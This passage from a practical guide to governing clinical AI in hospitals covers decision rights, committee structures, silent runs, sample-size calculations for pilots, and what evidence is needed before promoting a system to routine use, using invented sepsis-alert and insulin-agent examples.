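Hospitals differ in who makes the final decision. Parker, Economou and Silcox worked with six US health systems and interviewed others for *AI Governance in Health Systems*. Some health systems left the decision to whoever paid for the tool, some to a review committee, and some to senior executives who took the committee's advice. Other hospitals leave the decision to their existing clinical bodies.

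The best argument for giving a committee the power to decide is that it can refuse something a powerful person wants. CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee drawn from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. According to *Avoiding Missteps*, a report from the American Hospital Association's leadership summit, the committee had rejected 17 proposed uses. It also dropped the vendor of a note-writing tool during contract talks because the vendor couldn't meet its requirements on patient data. CommonSpirit had 260 active AI tools, but the number of proposals isn't public, so the 17 rejections show that the committee can refuse a proposal without showing how strict it is.

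Under Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*, the committee can vote only if at least six of its nine voting units are represented. An endorsement needs the approval of every voting member present, so any one of them can block it. The only other outcome is to defer. Sponsors should get the endorsement before they ask for IT resources or put a system into use. A separate committee handles funding requests.

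A unanimous vote makes it hard for one department to push its own product through, but it also makes the result depend on who attends. Suppose each unit sends one voter, and each voter has a 5% chance of objecting to a good proposal. If they vote independently, nine voters will defer the proposal 37% of the time and six voters 26%. Members talk to one another before voting, so the true figures are probably lower. Three units can miss the meeting, so the committee could also endorse a nursing tool with no one from nursing informatics present. Pharmacy has no vote at all, which would be a serious gap if the proposal were for the insulin agent.

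Committees are also slow. Michigan's meets once a month for 90 minutes, so at 15 minutes per proposal it could consider six, with no time left for updates or restarts. The chairs do much of the groundwork beforehand and can call extra meetings. Joseph Sanford, the chief clinical informatics officer at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, told TechTarget that a policy is out of date as soon as a committee passes it.

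Committees also dilute responsibility. If all 25 members approved a system that later harmed someone, each could say that the others had agreed. Michigan partly avoids this by checking that each proposal has an executive sponsor and a technical owner, but a sponsor is the wrong person to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

An advisory committee with an executive decision-maker solves that problem most directly. *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) describes the American Medical Association's version. Executives set the direction and delegate the work, advisory councils review the technology, and front-line staff in each specialty help develop and deploy it. An executive can decide between meetings and assign staff and money, and can't blame a committee vote if things go wrong.

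This arrangement depends on the executive taking the advice. Parker and colleagues describe how a committee that recommends against a tool may have to work on reducing the risks it objected to if the decision-makers consider the tool a high priority. That can be a sensible compromise, or it can turn the review into a formality. Requiring the executive to give written reasons for overruling the committee would at least show which has happened.

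Conflicts of interest are worst where the budget holder decides, because the person who wants the tool also approves it. An executive who has promised savings has a milder version of the same conflict. This Week Health's *Less Magic, More Augmentation* reports a partial safeguard at Northwell Health, where the chief financial officer's staff must check any measures of return on investment before the executive committee sees them. A hospital could likewise have its quality department check the sponsor's figures on clinical results.

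Existing clinical bodies have the strongest claim to expertise. A pharmacy and therapeutics committee, for example, already knows how insulin use can go wrong and has authority over how the hospital uses it. A new AI committee would have to learn about those risks and negotiate for that authority. *Making AI Guidance a Part of Digital Health Governance* (Cheney, 2025) reports that Yale New Haven Health has taken a related approach by building AI into its existing governance of digital health.

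Nebraska Medicine goes furthest in this direction. Under the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Protections Policy* (2026) it shares with the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the bodies that coordinate AI give advice but do not approve or deploy individual systems. The established clinical bodies keep responsibility for clinical validation and decisions about patient safety. This leaves authority with the people who have the relevant knowledge, but the policy is unclear about emergencies. When someone escalates a concern, the AI oversight committee chooses a response, which may include suspending the system, but "final decisions" belong to the responsible operational, clinical, compliance or executive body. Staff might not know whether the committee can suspend the insulin agent or only ask another body to.

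Clinical bodies may also know little about AI, and some systems span several of them. The insulin agent concerns pharmacy, nursing and IT, and each could approve its own part without anyone reviewing the whole. Joyce and colleagues describe how Bryan Health addresses this. A central workgroup decides which proposals need a full review. For those, five groups (clinical, IT and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics) ask 12 questions each, and the workgroup combines the results into one risk profile.

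Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, has no separate AI committee either. It wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every board committee and gave cross-functional groups called PULSE teams the power to approve AI systems. The teams aim to approve or reject an idea within 30 days, but AHA doesn't report how often they meet that target. The target can't be compared directly with Michigan's timetable. Michigan runs new models silently for six months before deciding on clinical use, so an approval after 30 days must rest on less evidence from local patients.

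The same PULSE team evaluates, approves and deploys a system, which is probably why the process can be quick. This overlap is also the main weakness of the process, because a team that has spent weeks preparing a system will find it harder to stop that system. Joyce and colleagues recommend a governance team separate from the team that deploys the tool, with no members in common if possible. WellSpan Health has a similar conflict because it develops some of its AI with outside partners. It uses clear criteria for going ahead, which help most if the hospital sets them before seeing the results.

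For the texter, a manager's decision after a quick privacy and security check is enough. For high and critical systems, the best arrangement combines parts of all three. The clinical body that knows the subject reviews the system, an AI committee can delay it, and one executive makes the decision and is accountable for it. This adds a step, which seems justified for a system that can change insulin doses.

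### How these bodies work in practice

Hospitals commonly spread accountability for evaluating predictive AI across several people and committees. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, the ONC brief on 2024 data, reports that among hospitals with predictive AI, 66% said a committee or task force for predictive AI was accountable for evaluating it, 60% named department leaders, 56% a committee for clinical decision support, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. More than half named at least three of these.

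This overlap isn't necessarily bad, because the question was about evaluating AI and several bodies can usefully evaluate the same system. The brief compares the pattern to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check financial models. The overlap becomes a problem if the three or four bodies each think another one makes the final decision.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* summarises interviews with 17 people at 13 academic medical centres between October 2022 and January 2023. Some centres had explicit procedures for reviewing predictive models, some were adapting the procedures they used for older software, and in others a single person decided whether to put a model into use. A single decision-maker is fast and clearly accountable, but nobody has to check that person's judgment, and the process may be lost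 when they leave. The interviews are almost four years old, so this arrangement may be rarer now.

Approval is only one of several decisions that someone has to make. Kim, Boag and colleagues (2023) interviewed 89 professionals in health care and related fields and identified eight key decision points in the adoption of AI. A hospital that names a decision-maker only for the purchase has not established who decides at most of these points.

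The later decisions are the most likely to have no one assigned to them. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that nearly every health system now has a working process for reviewing new AI, but that it is much less clear who checks a tool 18 months after launch. It may overstate how many have a working process. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), published the same month, described a survey of more than two dozen health system leaders, in which many organisations were still building their governance.

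*Operationalizing Responsible Ethical and Equitable AI* (Kramer, 2026) describes FAIR-AI, a review process that specialists in ethics, law, security, clinical care and data science designed together. Kramer and colleagues interviewed executives, compliance and legal leaders, and data developers in one large health system before the design and again soon after its approval. Beforehand, interviewees wanted human oversight and a lighter review for low-risk tools. Afterwards, they stressed consistent and timely reviews, and monitoring once a tool was in use. The first round also included five patients and five clinicians, but the second included neither group, so it can't show whether patients and clinicians think the process works.

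Nurses and patients are missing from decisions elsewhere too. *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* surveyed 36 US research centres, 21 of which also answered for an affiliated hospital. Senior leaders took part in decisions about generative AI at 94.4% of the centres. Nurses took part significantly less than senior leaders, researchers or IT staff. Their limited involvement is a poor fit for a tool like the sepsis alert, which nurses would have to answer ten or eleven times a day.

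Patients are harder to include. Parker and colleagues found that health systems wanted to involve them but faced legal and practical difficulties in showing outsiders the full review. Some consulted existing patient committees, and others brought in ethicists who knew about patients' opinions. A committee that includes every recommended profession may still not consider which patients a system fails. *Equity and AI governance at academic medical centers* also drew on 17 people at 13 institutions, and only a minority reported considering inequity, racism or bias in their governance.

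Studies like these can't show which structure is safest, because they record what people say about their own organisations. Parker and colleagues conclude that quite different structures can be effective, but their six partner health systems already had AI governance and helped describe it.

### When clinical and security officers disagree

Suppose the chief medical officer wants to start the insulin agent's pilot because a ward has had several dosing errors, but the security officer has found that an attacker could take over the agent's account. The HSCC's order of priority for such cases puts patient safety first. If a security risk could harm patients, the hospital may not use the system until someone has reduced the risk, however large the clinical benefit. The committee may accept other risks in writing, with temporary safeguards and a deadline for the repair.

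An attacker who controlled the agent could change doses, so the pilot has to wait. If the flaw exposed only the times of past doses, the committee could let the pilot start, restrict access to the data and give the vendor a month to fix the flaw. If the chief medical officer or CMIO, the security officer and the privacy officer still disagree, any of them can take the matter to senior executives. The hospital should name one executive, presumably the chief executive, to settle the dispute by a set deadline, because it can otherwise last for months.

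The rule is harder to apply to a system already in use. If a flaw would let an attacker silence the sepsis alert, a strict reading would require the hospital to switch the alert off. But the alert finds 80 cases a month, and without it staff might recognise some of them later. Switching it off would cause a certain loss to prevent a possible one. The HSCC also suggests weighing benefits against risks, including how badly clinicians need the system, which is hard to reconcile with ruling a system out whatever its benefit. A hospital could apply the strict rule to new systems and weigh benefits against risks for those that patients already depend on.

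Anyone copying the HSCC's model charter for an AI committee should check its version of the priorities, which omits the rule about security risks that could harm patients and skips from number 2 to number 4. The charter also leaves a blank where the hospital chooses whether its committee decides or advises. If nobody fills it in, the officers may argue about that too.

### What the board needs to see

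A board shouldn't approve individual systems, except perhaps the most dangerous ones. The HSCC recommends that the board write down its limits on risk, including the highest autonomy level the hospital may use in clinical decisions without the board's specific knowledge. If the invented hospital's board set that limit at Level 2, management would have to tell the board before the insulin agent could change doses by itself.

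The HSCC also recommends a report to the board at least every quarter. The report should give the number of systems in each tier and at each autonomy level, and describe incidents, near misses and new risks. One of the more useful figures is the number of clinical systems that depend on the same base model, since a single change by the company that makes it could affect them all. The template also has lines for unlisted systems found that quarter, systems awaiting review, and updates that failed their checks. Together, these items give the board a fair idea of whether the process is keeping up.

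CommonSpirit's dashboard shows its 260 AI tools next to the 120 deaths in North American hospital parking lots and garages last year. The comparison is meant to show that risk is everywhere in health care and that AI isn't uniquely dangerous. A board would learn more from seeing how many of those tools someone had checked since the last meeting.

Intermountain gives each board committee a share of AI oversight. The committee that oversees quality can look at clinical harm, and the one that oversees finance can look at billing. Someone still has to combine what they find, because a base model used in both areas might not seem concerning to either committee alone. The HSCC warns that directors could face personal liability if they fail to exercise reasonable oversight of AI.

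### Combining roles in a small hospital

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* found that published frameworks often assume resources that smaller organisations lack. For hospitals with fewer than 200 beds, the HSCC recommends assigning AI oversight to an existing committee, such as quality or compliance, with one leader as a part-time coordinator. It recommends a standing AI subcommittee under an existing body for hospitals with 200 to 500 beds, and a full committee that reports to the board for larger ones.

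The HSCC suggests that a small hospital form a separate committee only once it passes a threshold, for example five active AI systems or any system in the high or critical tier. Most small hospitals that use AI would probably pass it quickly, since one sepsis alert system is enough. The guide's other minimum, that every decision include clinical, security and privacy perspectives, is more useful.

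Three or four people can fill the necessary roles. The chief medical officer can make the clinical decisions, the head of IT can also cover security, and the compliance officer can also cover privacy. A senior nurse who runs the quality programme can check the results. They could meet within a day if necessary. The only roles that should not be combined are sponsor and decision-maker, so if the chief medical officer proposes a system, the chief executive should decide.

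Small teams have to make trade-offs. Parker and colleagues found that some governance teams of one to three people concentrated on the developer's own performance figures, IT, privacy and law, and judged local performance through informal pilots or after launch. A small hospital that belongs to a larger hospital system can avoid some of these trade-offs by using the system's central review and keeping the final decision for itself. Some of the large systems in the study already worked this way.

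### Decision rights for the three systems

If the invented hospital's 20,000 patients a year stay five days on average, it fills about 274 beds on a typical day, so it would have an AI subcommittee under its quality and patient safety committee. The table below combines the guides, the health systems' arrangements and the arguments above, and a hospital would have to adapt it.

A written objection from any required reviewer puts the decision on hold until the chief executive settles it. If the accountable person sponsored the system, the chief executive becomes the accountable person instead. Staff with the authority to stop the system can order a pause without review. The accountable role stays mostly the same from one decision to the next, because each handover could cause confusion.

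| System | Decision | Required reviewers | Accountable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder texter | Pilot | Outpatient manager, security officer, privacy officer | Chief information officer |
| | Promotion | Outpatient manager, privacy officer | Chief information officer |
| | Change | Outpatient manager, IT staff who tested the change | Chief information officer |
| | Pause | None beforehand | System owner |
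| | Restart | Outpatient manager, IT; security and privacy officers if data were at risk | Chief information officer |
| | Retirement | Outpatient manager, privacy officer | Chief information officer |
| Sepsis alert | Pilot | AI subcommittee, nurse and physician leads of the pilot wards, security officer, privacy officer | Chief medical officer |
| | Promotion | AI subcommittee, quality and patient safety committee, chief nursing officer | Chief medical officer |
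| | Change | Nurse and physician leads, IT, security officer | Chief medical officer |
| | Pause | None beforehand | Chief medical officer |
| | Restart | Patient safety officer, nurse and physician leads, IT, security officer | Chief medical officer |
| | Retirement | Chief nursing officer, chief information officer, privacy officer | Chief medical officer |
| Insulin agent | Pilot | Pharmacy and therapeutics committee, AI subcommittee, chief nursing officer, patient safety officer, security officer, privacy officer; the board hears first | Chief medical officer |
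| | Promotion | The same reviewers, plus the quality and patient safety committee; the board hears first | Chief medical officer |
| | Change | Pharmacy and therapeutics committee, patient safety officer, IT, security officer | Chief medical officer |
| | Pause | None beforehand | Chief medical officer |
| | Restart | Pharmacy and therapeutics committee, patient safety officer, chief nursing officer, IT, security officer | Chief medical officer |
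| | Retirement | Pharmacy and therapeutics committee, chief nursing officer, chief information officer, privacy officer | Chief medical officer |

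## Approving a pilot

A pilot is the first stage at which an AI system can affect patients, so the system's risk tier should determine how much checking comes first. *Governing Patient-Facing AI-Generated Video in Digital Health* (Hu and Jiang, 2026) proposes a similar rule for AI-made videos that explain care to patients. Low-risk videos that closely follow an approved format would get an expedited review, while a clinician or health educator, an ethicist and a safety or IT lead would discuss new or riskier ones more fully.

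Other hospital AI can follow the same pattern. Low-tier tools can take a fast route, and so can medium-tier tools that don't influence treatment, such as the reminder texter. The sepsis alert and the insulin agent need the full route of a review, a silent run and then limited live use. A medium-tier tool that influences treatment could take the full route with a shorter silent run.

### The fast route

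The sponsor first registers the tool in the hospital's inventory. Duke University's health system requires this for algorithms that involve patient care, and Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* lists ownership and accountability among the benefits. The privacy officer then checks which patient data the tool uses and where they go, and the security officer checks who could get into the tool. The privacy officer might object if a message from the texter names the cancer clinic, because anyone who picks up the phone can read it.

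A department head then approves the pilot, unless that person sponsored the tool. The outpatient manager sponsored the texter, so the chief information officer approves its pilot instead. The privacy officer and the security officer can each move a tool to the full route if they find something worrying. Three people reviewing a short file should be able to finish within two weeks, and the hospital should make that the deadline.

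### The full route and Duke's checkpoints

Reviewers on the full route look at the system twice, before the silent run and before staff see any output, so the sponsor has to prepare a file for each review. Duke publishes useful templates for both. Its review body, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, began adding models to its portfolio in January 2021 and was managing 52 when *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) described it. The framework was a response to many organisations putting models into use without clearly understanding the effect on care, and often without a plan for monitoring them. According to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*, a main committee and three specialised subcommittees follow each model from development into everyday use.

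Duke Health's *Impact Potential Checkpoint* (2024) covers the evidence from past records. The team has to define the correct answer it will judge the model against, review a small set of charts, and justify the threshold at which the model prompts action. For a product from outside, Duke also looks for published evidence and a plan for local testing. Duke's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024) then covers missing data, results from current patients, staff training, a monitoring plan, and criteria for updating or withdrawing the tool. Duke's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) calls for a report after launch on performance, clinical impact, and adoption.

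These are Duke's "fast track" checkpoints, so they are a reasonable minimum for a high-consequence tool elsewhere. The table below combines them with the HSCC's launch requirements.

| Part of the file | Fast route | Full route, before the silent run | Full route, before live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended use, expected benefit, system owner | The same, plus eligible patients and prohibited uses | Any changes since the silent run |
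| Evidence | A short trial, such as messages to staff phones | Published studies, results on past records, definition of a correct answer | Silent-run results, overall and by patient group |
| Effect on work | One paragraph | Workflow diagram, reasons for the threshold | Screenshots, training materials, expected alerts per shift |
| Data and security | Data used, results of the two officers' checks | The same, plus any data-sharing agreement | Missing-data report, tests of access controls and logs |
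| Failure | How to switch it off and do the work by hand | Likely effects of false alarms, misses and other errors | Stopping rule, practised fallback, plan for going back to the earlier set-up |

Duke calls the items on its lists "potential supportive evidence", which leaves the committee free to accept less. A hospital that wants a minimum should say which items are required. Duke's forms also don't specify which groups of patients the fairness results must cover, so a sponsor could address fairness in a single sentence. The hospital should name the groups before the silent run, because the size of the smallest group largely determines how long the run has to last.

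### Running a system silently

For the sepsis alert, a silent run could go as follows.

1. Reviewers write down what counts as a correct alert. They need a definition of sepsis and a latest useful time, since an alert that arrives after the first dose of antibiotics is little help.
2. IT staff connect the alert to live data, record its version and threshold, and hide its output from the wards.
3. For a week or two they look only for technical faults, such as missing blood tests or results in the wrong units.
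4. The count then begins, and the system logs the time of every alert. If the vendor changes the model, the count starts again.
5. After patients have gone home, clinicians read charts and decide who had sepsis, without knowing whether the alert fired.
6. An analyst works out the share of cases caught in time, the share of alerts that were right and the number of alerts per shift, for all patients and for each group.
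7. The reviewers give their advice, and the chief medical officer approves a pilot, extends the silent run or ends it.

Reading charts takes the most work. In a typical month the alert flags 320 of the hospital's 1,667 patients, and the 20 cases it misses are among the other 1,347. A random sample of 200 of those charts would turn up about three of the missed cases. It is more efficient to search the records for patients who had, say, a blood culture and several days of antibiotics, and to read those charts. Counting only the cases that doctors diagnosed at the time would take even less work, but it would leave out the patients whom both the doctors and the alert missed, making the alert look better than it is.

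Waiting until discharge also spares reviewers a dilemma, because they could hardly keep quiet about a live warning for a patient still on the ward.

A test on old records can't replace a silent run on live data. Old records may list a blood result under the time the nurse drew the sample, even if it reached the chart an hour later. A model tested on those records would then get the result earlier than it could in practice. *DEPLOYR* describes how a Stanford team ran 12 models silently inside the hospital's record system to predict laboratory results. The team concluded that silent runs are necessary because performance on live data varies.

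Michigan Medicine limits each pilot to six months. Before a pilot starts, the committee's chairs check that the hospital needs the tool, that the data are available and that neither the hospital nor its existing vendors already have something similar. The committee may also run several similar models in the background and compare them, which is a cheap way to choose between vendors.

Some teams have moved much faster. *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system to optimize COVID-19 hospital admission decisions* describes a tool that helped emergency physicians decide which COVID-19 patients to admit. The tool began running silently on 25 November 2020. The first of five emergency departments saw its output 13 days later, and the last saw it after 90 days. The team trained clinicians before each start and tracked admissions, intensive care, deaths within 24 hours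 and return visits within 72 hours, with separate figures for the silent and visible periods. A 13-day silent run is easy to defend in a pandemic. The staggered start is worth copying at other times too, because departments that can't yet see the output serve as a comparison for those that can.

### How many cases are enough

The length of a silent run matters less than the number of sepsis cases in it. If the alert catches 80% of n cases, the 95% margin of error on that figure is

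margin = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

| Cases | Source at the invented hospital | Margin | Plausible true sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All patients, one month | 8 points | 72% to 88% |
| 600 | All patients, six months | 3 points | 77% to 83% |
| 60 | A group with a tenth of the cases, six months | 10 points | 70% to 90% |

One month of data can show that an alert is useless, but not whether it is good or mediocre. Six months gives a reliable overall figure, which is a good argument for Michigan's rule at a hospital of this size. A hospital with ten sepsis cases a month would have only 60 after six months, and its overall result would be as imprecise as the subgroup result is here.

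The alert's performance in subgroups is still hard to measure. With 60 cases in one group and 540 in the rest, its sensitivity would have to differ by about 11 percentage points before the hospital could be reasonably confident that the gap wasn't chance. Narrowing the subgroup's margin of error to 5 points would take 246 cases, or about two years. Few hospitals would wait that long, and they probably shouldn't, since patients may be missing out on a good alert. It would help to pool results with other hospitals that run the same version and to continue counting cases during and after the pilot.

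The hospital can learn about false alarms much sooner because alerts are more common than cases. After one month and 320 alerts, the 25% share of correct alerts has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If nurses say they couldn't cope with ten alerts a day, the hospital can raise the threshold or drop the product without waiting six months.

The formula accounts only for chance. It does not correct for a poor definition of sepsis, or for a silent run that missed flu season because it ran only in summer.

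### What a silent run cannot show

A silent run can't show how staff will respond to the output. Suppose nurses act promptly on three-quarters of the alert's 80 correct warnings a month, so that 60 patients get prompt action. If the 240 false alarms wear the nurses down until they act promptly on only half of the correct warnings, that number falls to 40. The silent run's results would be the same in both cases.

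Staff can also trust the alert too much. A nurse who thinks a patient looks ill might wait because the alert hasn't fired, and some of the 20 patients it misses each month could then get treatment later than they would have without it.

A model's accuracy becomes harder to interpret once people act on its predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. For example, if a model predicts that certain patients won't survive intensive care and physicians stop offering it to them, more of those patients will die and the model will look accurate. A pilot therefore has to measure what happens to patients as well as whether the predictions come true.

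In a silent run of the insulin agent, reviewers can compare each dose it proposes with the dose the nurse gave, but they can't see what the agent's dose would have done to the patient. The next blood-sugar reading reflects the nurse's dose, so the run also doesn't test how the agent responds to the results of its own mistakes. A silent run can catch absurd doses, but only live use can show whether a whole day of the agent's dosing is safe. This is a strong reason to begin the pilot with the agent only suggesting doses.

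### What the approval must fix in advance

The approval should state where the pilot takes place, which patients it includes, when it ends, what counts as success, what would stop it early, who owns the system and how staff will work without it. The figures below are invented, and the clinicians involved would have to set their own.

| Term | Sepsis alert | Insulin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Two medical wards | One ward, with the agent only suggesting doses |
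| Patients | Adults not already on treatment for sepsis | Adults on insulin, except pregnant patients and those in a diabetic emergency |
| End date | Three months after the start | Six weeks after the start |
| Success measure | Nurses assess at least 80% of flagged patients within 30 minutes | No more low blood-sugar readings per patient than on a similar ward |
| Stopping rule | Nurses assess fewer than half of flagged patients on time in any two weeks, or the alert contributes to serious harm | Any suggested dose above the written maximum, or a severe low after a suggested dose |
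| System owner | A senior nurse on one of the wards | The diabetes pharmacist |
| Fallback procedure | Nurses' usual sepsis checks | The written dosing protocol |

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* adds some useful items, including prohibited uses, a route for reporting incidents and a procedure for updates. It also advises hospitals to keep their own record of the version in use rather than rely on the vendor's.

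The success measure for the sepsis alert is how often nurses respond to it, because a small pilot can't measure much else. If the two wards have a tenth of the hospital's sepsis cases, three months will produce only 30, and the margin of error on sensitivity would be 14 points. The pilot is also too small to show a reduction in deaths. But the wards will get about 96 alerts, enough to measure an 80% response rate to within about 8 points. Chance alone is also unlikely to trigger the stopping rule. With about 15 alerts every two weeks, nurses whose long-run response rate is 80% would respond to fewer than half in a given two-week period less than 1% of the time.

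Very short pilots provide even less evidence. *An implementation framework and a feasibility evaluation of a clinical decision support system* describes a one-month test of a diabetes alert, under ethics approval, at an NHS mental-health trust in Britain. The software produced 22 alerts from 198 patients, and all 22 reached staff with correct information. This is good evidence that the connections worked, but a system that got one alert in eight wrong would still have a 5% chance of producing 22 correct ones in a row.

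The hospital should also decide what it will do if the results are neither good nor bad. *AEGIS*, a framework for medical AI that changes after launch, uses preset thresholds to sort each version into approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. A test on sepsis prediction produced all four outcomes. Preset thresholds make it harder for a disappointed sponsor to redefine success. A committee is still necessary because it can react to a problem that nobody thought to measure.

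### When a pilot counts as research

Under US federal rules, a project is research if it is a systematic investigation designed to produce knowledge that applies beyond the hospital. Research on patients generally needs review by an ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US. If the hospital only wants to know whether to keep its own sepsis alert, the pilot is usually quality improvement and doesn't need the board's approval. If it randomly assigns wards to the alert to find out whether such alerts save lives in general, the pilot is research. A plan to publish the results doesn't determine whether a pilot is research.

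The FDA has separate rules for studies of medical devices it hasn't authorised. These rules can require review board approval even if the hospital isn't trying to produce generalisable knowledge, and they could well apply to the insulin agent.

Duke Health warns sponsors at its first two checkpoints that the committee may require an approved IRB protocol before clinical use. The Health Sector Coordinating Council is stricter, telling hospitals to get IRB authorisation for any secondary use of clinical data. Read literally, this guidance could require IRB review of every silent run, which seems excessive when the hospital is only checking a tool for its own patients. Review makes more sense if the vendor will keep the data to improve its product.

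Sponsors shouldn't decide whether their project is research or quality improvement, because they have an obvious reason to call it quality improvement. The IRB's office can decide and put the answer in writing. It should do so before the silent run, since the hospital can't get approval for research it has already done on patients.

### Pilots that nobody ends

A pilot can last for years because nobody complains about it. Staff get used to the tool, the people who set it up change jobs, and it becomes part of routine care without anyone deciding that it should. The evidence on how often this happens is mostly indirect. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review of 25 frameworks for implementing clinical AI, in which 84% covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after launch. Bhagavathula and Williams (2026), in *Making AI Safety Routine*, write that AI is moving quickly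 from pilots into routine operations while many health systems lack a clear way to monitor it.

*From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite failure, in which promising tools never get beyond the pilot because their ownership is unclear and their funding is temporary. In both failures, nobody has to make a decision by a particular date.

Tian and colleagues' own example is an 18-month project at a large hospital in Hebei, China. One of its tools, a chatbot that questions patients before they see a doctor, ran for over a year and completed more than 24,000 interactions in five outpatient departments. They offer these figures as evidence that the project got past the pilot stage, but say the figures don't measure clinical effectiveness. A hospital that judged a pilot by usage alone could easily keep a popular tool that doesn't help patients.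 The Hebei hospital also suspended one of its AI pathways until it had settled who could authorise updates, a question to answer before a pilot starts.

The simplest remedy is to give the approval an end date, after which the system goes back to running silently unless someone has decided otherwise. IT staff can set the date in the software on the first day. Patients could lose a useful alert because a committee missed a meeting. To prevent this, the hospital can schedule the decision three weeks before the end date and let the chief medical officer extend the pilot once, for a fixed period and with written reasons.

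Hospitals also have to deal with pilots that overran long ago. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes a health system with a shorter review process for tools that were in use before its governance began. This is practical because a full silent run would mean switching off a tool that staff rely on. But the shorter review should still include an analysis of the tool's past output on local patients. Otherwise, teams could get a tool approved more easily by using it before it was reviewed.

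### When review takes too long

Slow review also has drawbacks. At Michigan Medicine, a request that just misses a monthly meeting waits about four weeks, the silent run takes six months, and the decision on clinical use may take another four weeks. The total is about eight months, even if the committee never defers the request. Intermountain Health's target is 30 days. Both are planned times, and the actual times may be longer.

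Staff who get tired of waiting for approval may use unapproved tools, which the HSCC calls "shadow AI". It advises hospitals to publish a list of approved tools, forbid staff to enter patient data into outside ones and, where feasible, block or log such transfers. It is unclear how much shadow AI is due to slow review, since some staff would use a familiar chatbot however quickly the committee worked.

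The risk that staff will use a tool without approval depends on the tool. Nobody can set up a private sepsis alert or insulin agent, because these need a live feed from the hospital's records, but a physician can open a chatbot on a phone in a few seconds and paste in a patient's history. The hospital can therefore take its time over the systems that most need a long review, and should move quickly on the general-purpose writing and search tools that staff can get for themselves. A ban on unapproved tools is much easier to enforce if the hospital can offer approved versions within weeks.

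Much of the delay on the full route comes from waiting rather than testing. Censinet's *Building Effective AI Governance in Health Care*, a vendor's account of a talk by Duke's chief health information officer, Eric Poon, recommends treating the speed of a review and its rigour as separate matters. For example, the chief medical officer could approve silent runs, which pose little risk to patients, between meetings, and reviewers could read the charts every month so that the results are ready when the run ends. For Michigan, these two changes could save more than a month without removing any cases from the evidence.

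## Promoting a pilot to routine use

A pilot can show that an AI system works on a few wards while the people who set it up watch it closely. Promotion extends the system to the rest of the hospital, so rare problems have more chances to occur. The invented hospital's sepsis alert fired about 96 times during its three-month pilot on two wards. In routine use it will fire about 3,840 times a year. Suppose one alert in 1,000 leads to serious harm, perhaps because a nurse leaves a sicker patient to answer it. The pilot had a 9% chance of including at least one such case, but routine use would produce about four a year.

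The larger scale also affects staff who work across wards. If every alert goes to the same on-call physician, that physician's calls rise from about one a day to ten or eleven. Meanwhile, the pilot team, who used to track down missing data and remind nurses what the alert meant, move on to other work.

Hospitals also come to depend on a system once it is in routine use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a sepsis model at four health systems. Ideally, the researchers would have run both versions silently, but the hospitals already relied on the models for patient care. A hospital that skips a test before promotion may be unable to run it later.

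### The promotion file

The accountable executive should be able to decide from a single file. For high and critical systems, it needs at least the following.

| Evidence | Minimum | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Cases caught and share of alerts that were right, on the hospital's own patients | The vendor's figures |
| Calibration | Predicted risk compared with the actual rate, in several risk bands | Evidence that the model ranks patients well |
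| Patient groups | The same results for each group named before the silent run | The vendor's statement that it tested for bias |
| Staff actions and patient outcomes | What staff did with the output and what happened to patients, against a comparison ward or period | A count of alerts or users |
| Workload | Alerts and staff time per shift at full scale | Favourable comments from the pilot wards |
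| Fallback | Results of a drill with the system off | A written procedure |
| Training | Share of users trained on each shift, including temporary staff | Slides sent by email |
| Version | Model version, threshold and settings during the tests | The product's name |
| Monitoring | Measures, intervals and the person who reads the results | Access to a dashboard |
| Owner | A named person with time for the job, and a deputy | A department |

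*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* found that the frameworks it reviewed commonly recommend local validation, user training and monitoring, but give much less guidance on judging outside products and measuring effects beyond accuracy. Most hospitals buy their AI, so they will have to work out some of these tests themselves.

Calibration is the least familiar item in the table. If a model gives 1,000 patients an average sepsis risk of 8%, about 80 of them should turn out to have sepsis. If only 60 do, the model overstates the risk by a third, even if it ranks the patients perfectly. Calibration matters most when clinicians see the percentage and act on it. If they see only an alert, the hospital can often correct the problem by moving the alert threshold.

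Accuracy on a vendor's data can also be misleading. The same review describes a public collection of chest images in which 80% of patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which is part of the treatment. A model trained on those images might learn to recognise the tube. It would then score well in testing but miss the untreated patients, who most need to be identified.

In 2024, Stanford Health Care's data science team published FURM, a method for assessing whether a model is fair, useful and reliable. It combines an ethical review, a simulation of the model's usefulness, a financial projection, a check of technical feasibility, and plans for deployment and monitoring. Of the first six systems the team assessed, two moved on to planning and implementation.

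The simulation is the part of FURM most worth copying because it accounts for how much work staff can take on. The sepsis alert produces 320 alerts a month, 80 of them correct. If nurses have time to answer only 240, and answer them in no particular order, they will reach about 60 of the 80 correctly flagged patients. Making the model more accurate might help less than adding a nurse. Stanford designed FURM for use before deployment, but the same calculation is more reliable after a pilot, when the hospital has measured how long each alert takes to answer. FURM is Stanford's own method, not a binding standard, and a hospital that wants to use it should ask Stanford for the current version.

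### What Epic's figures missed at Michigan

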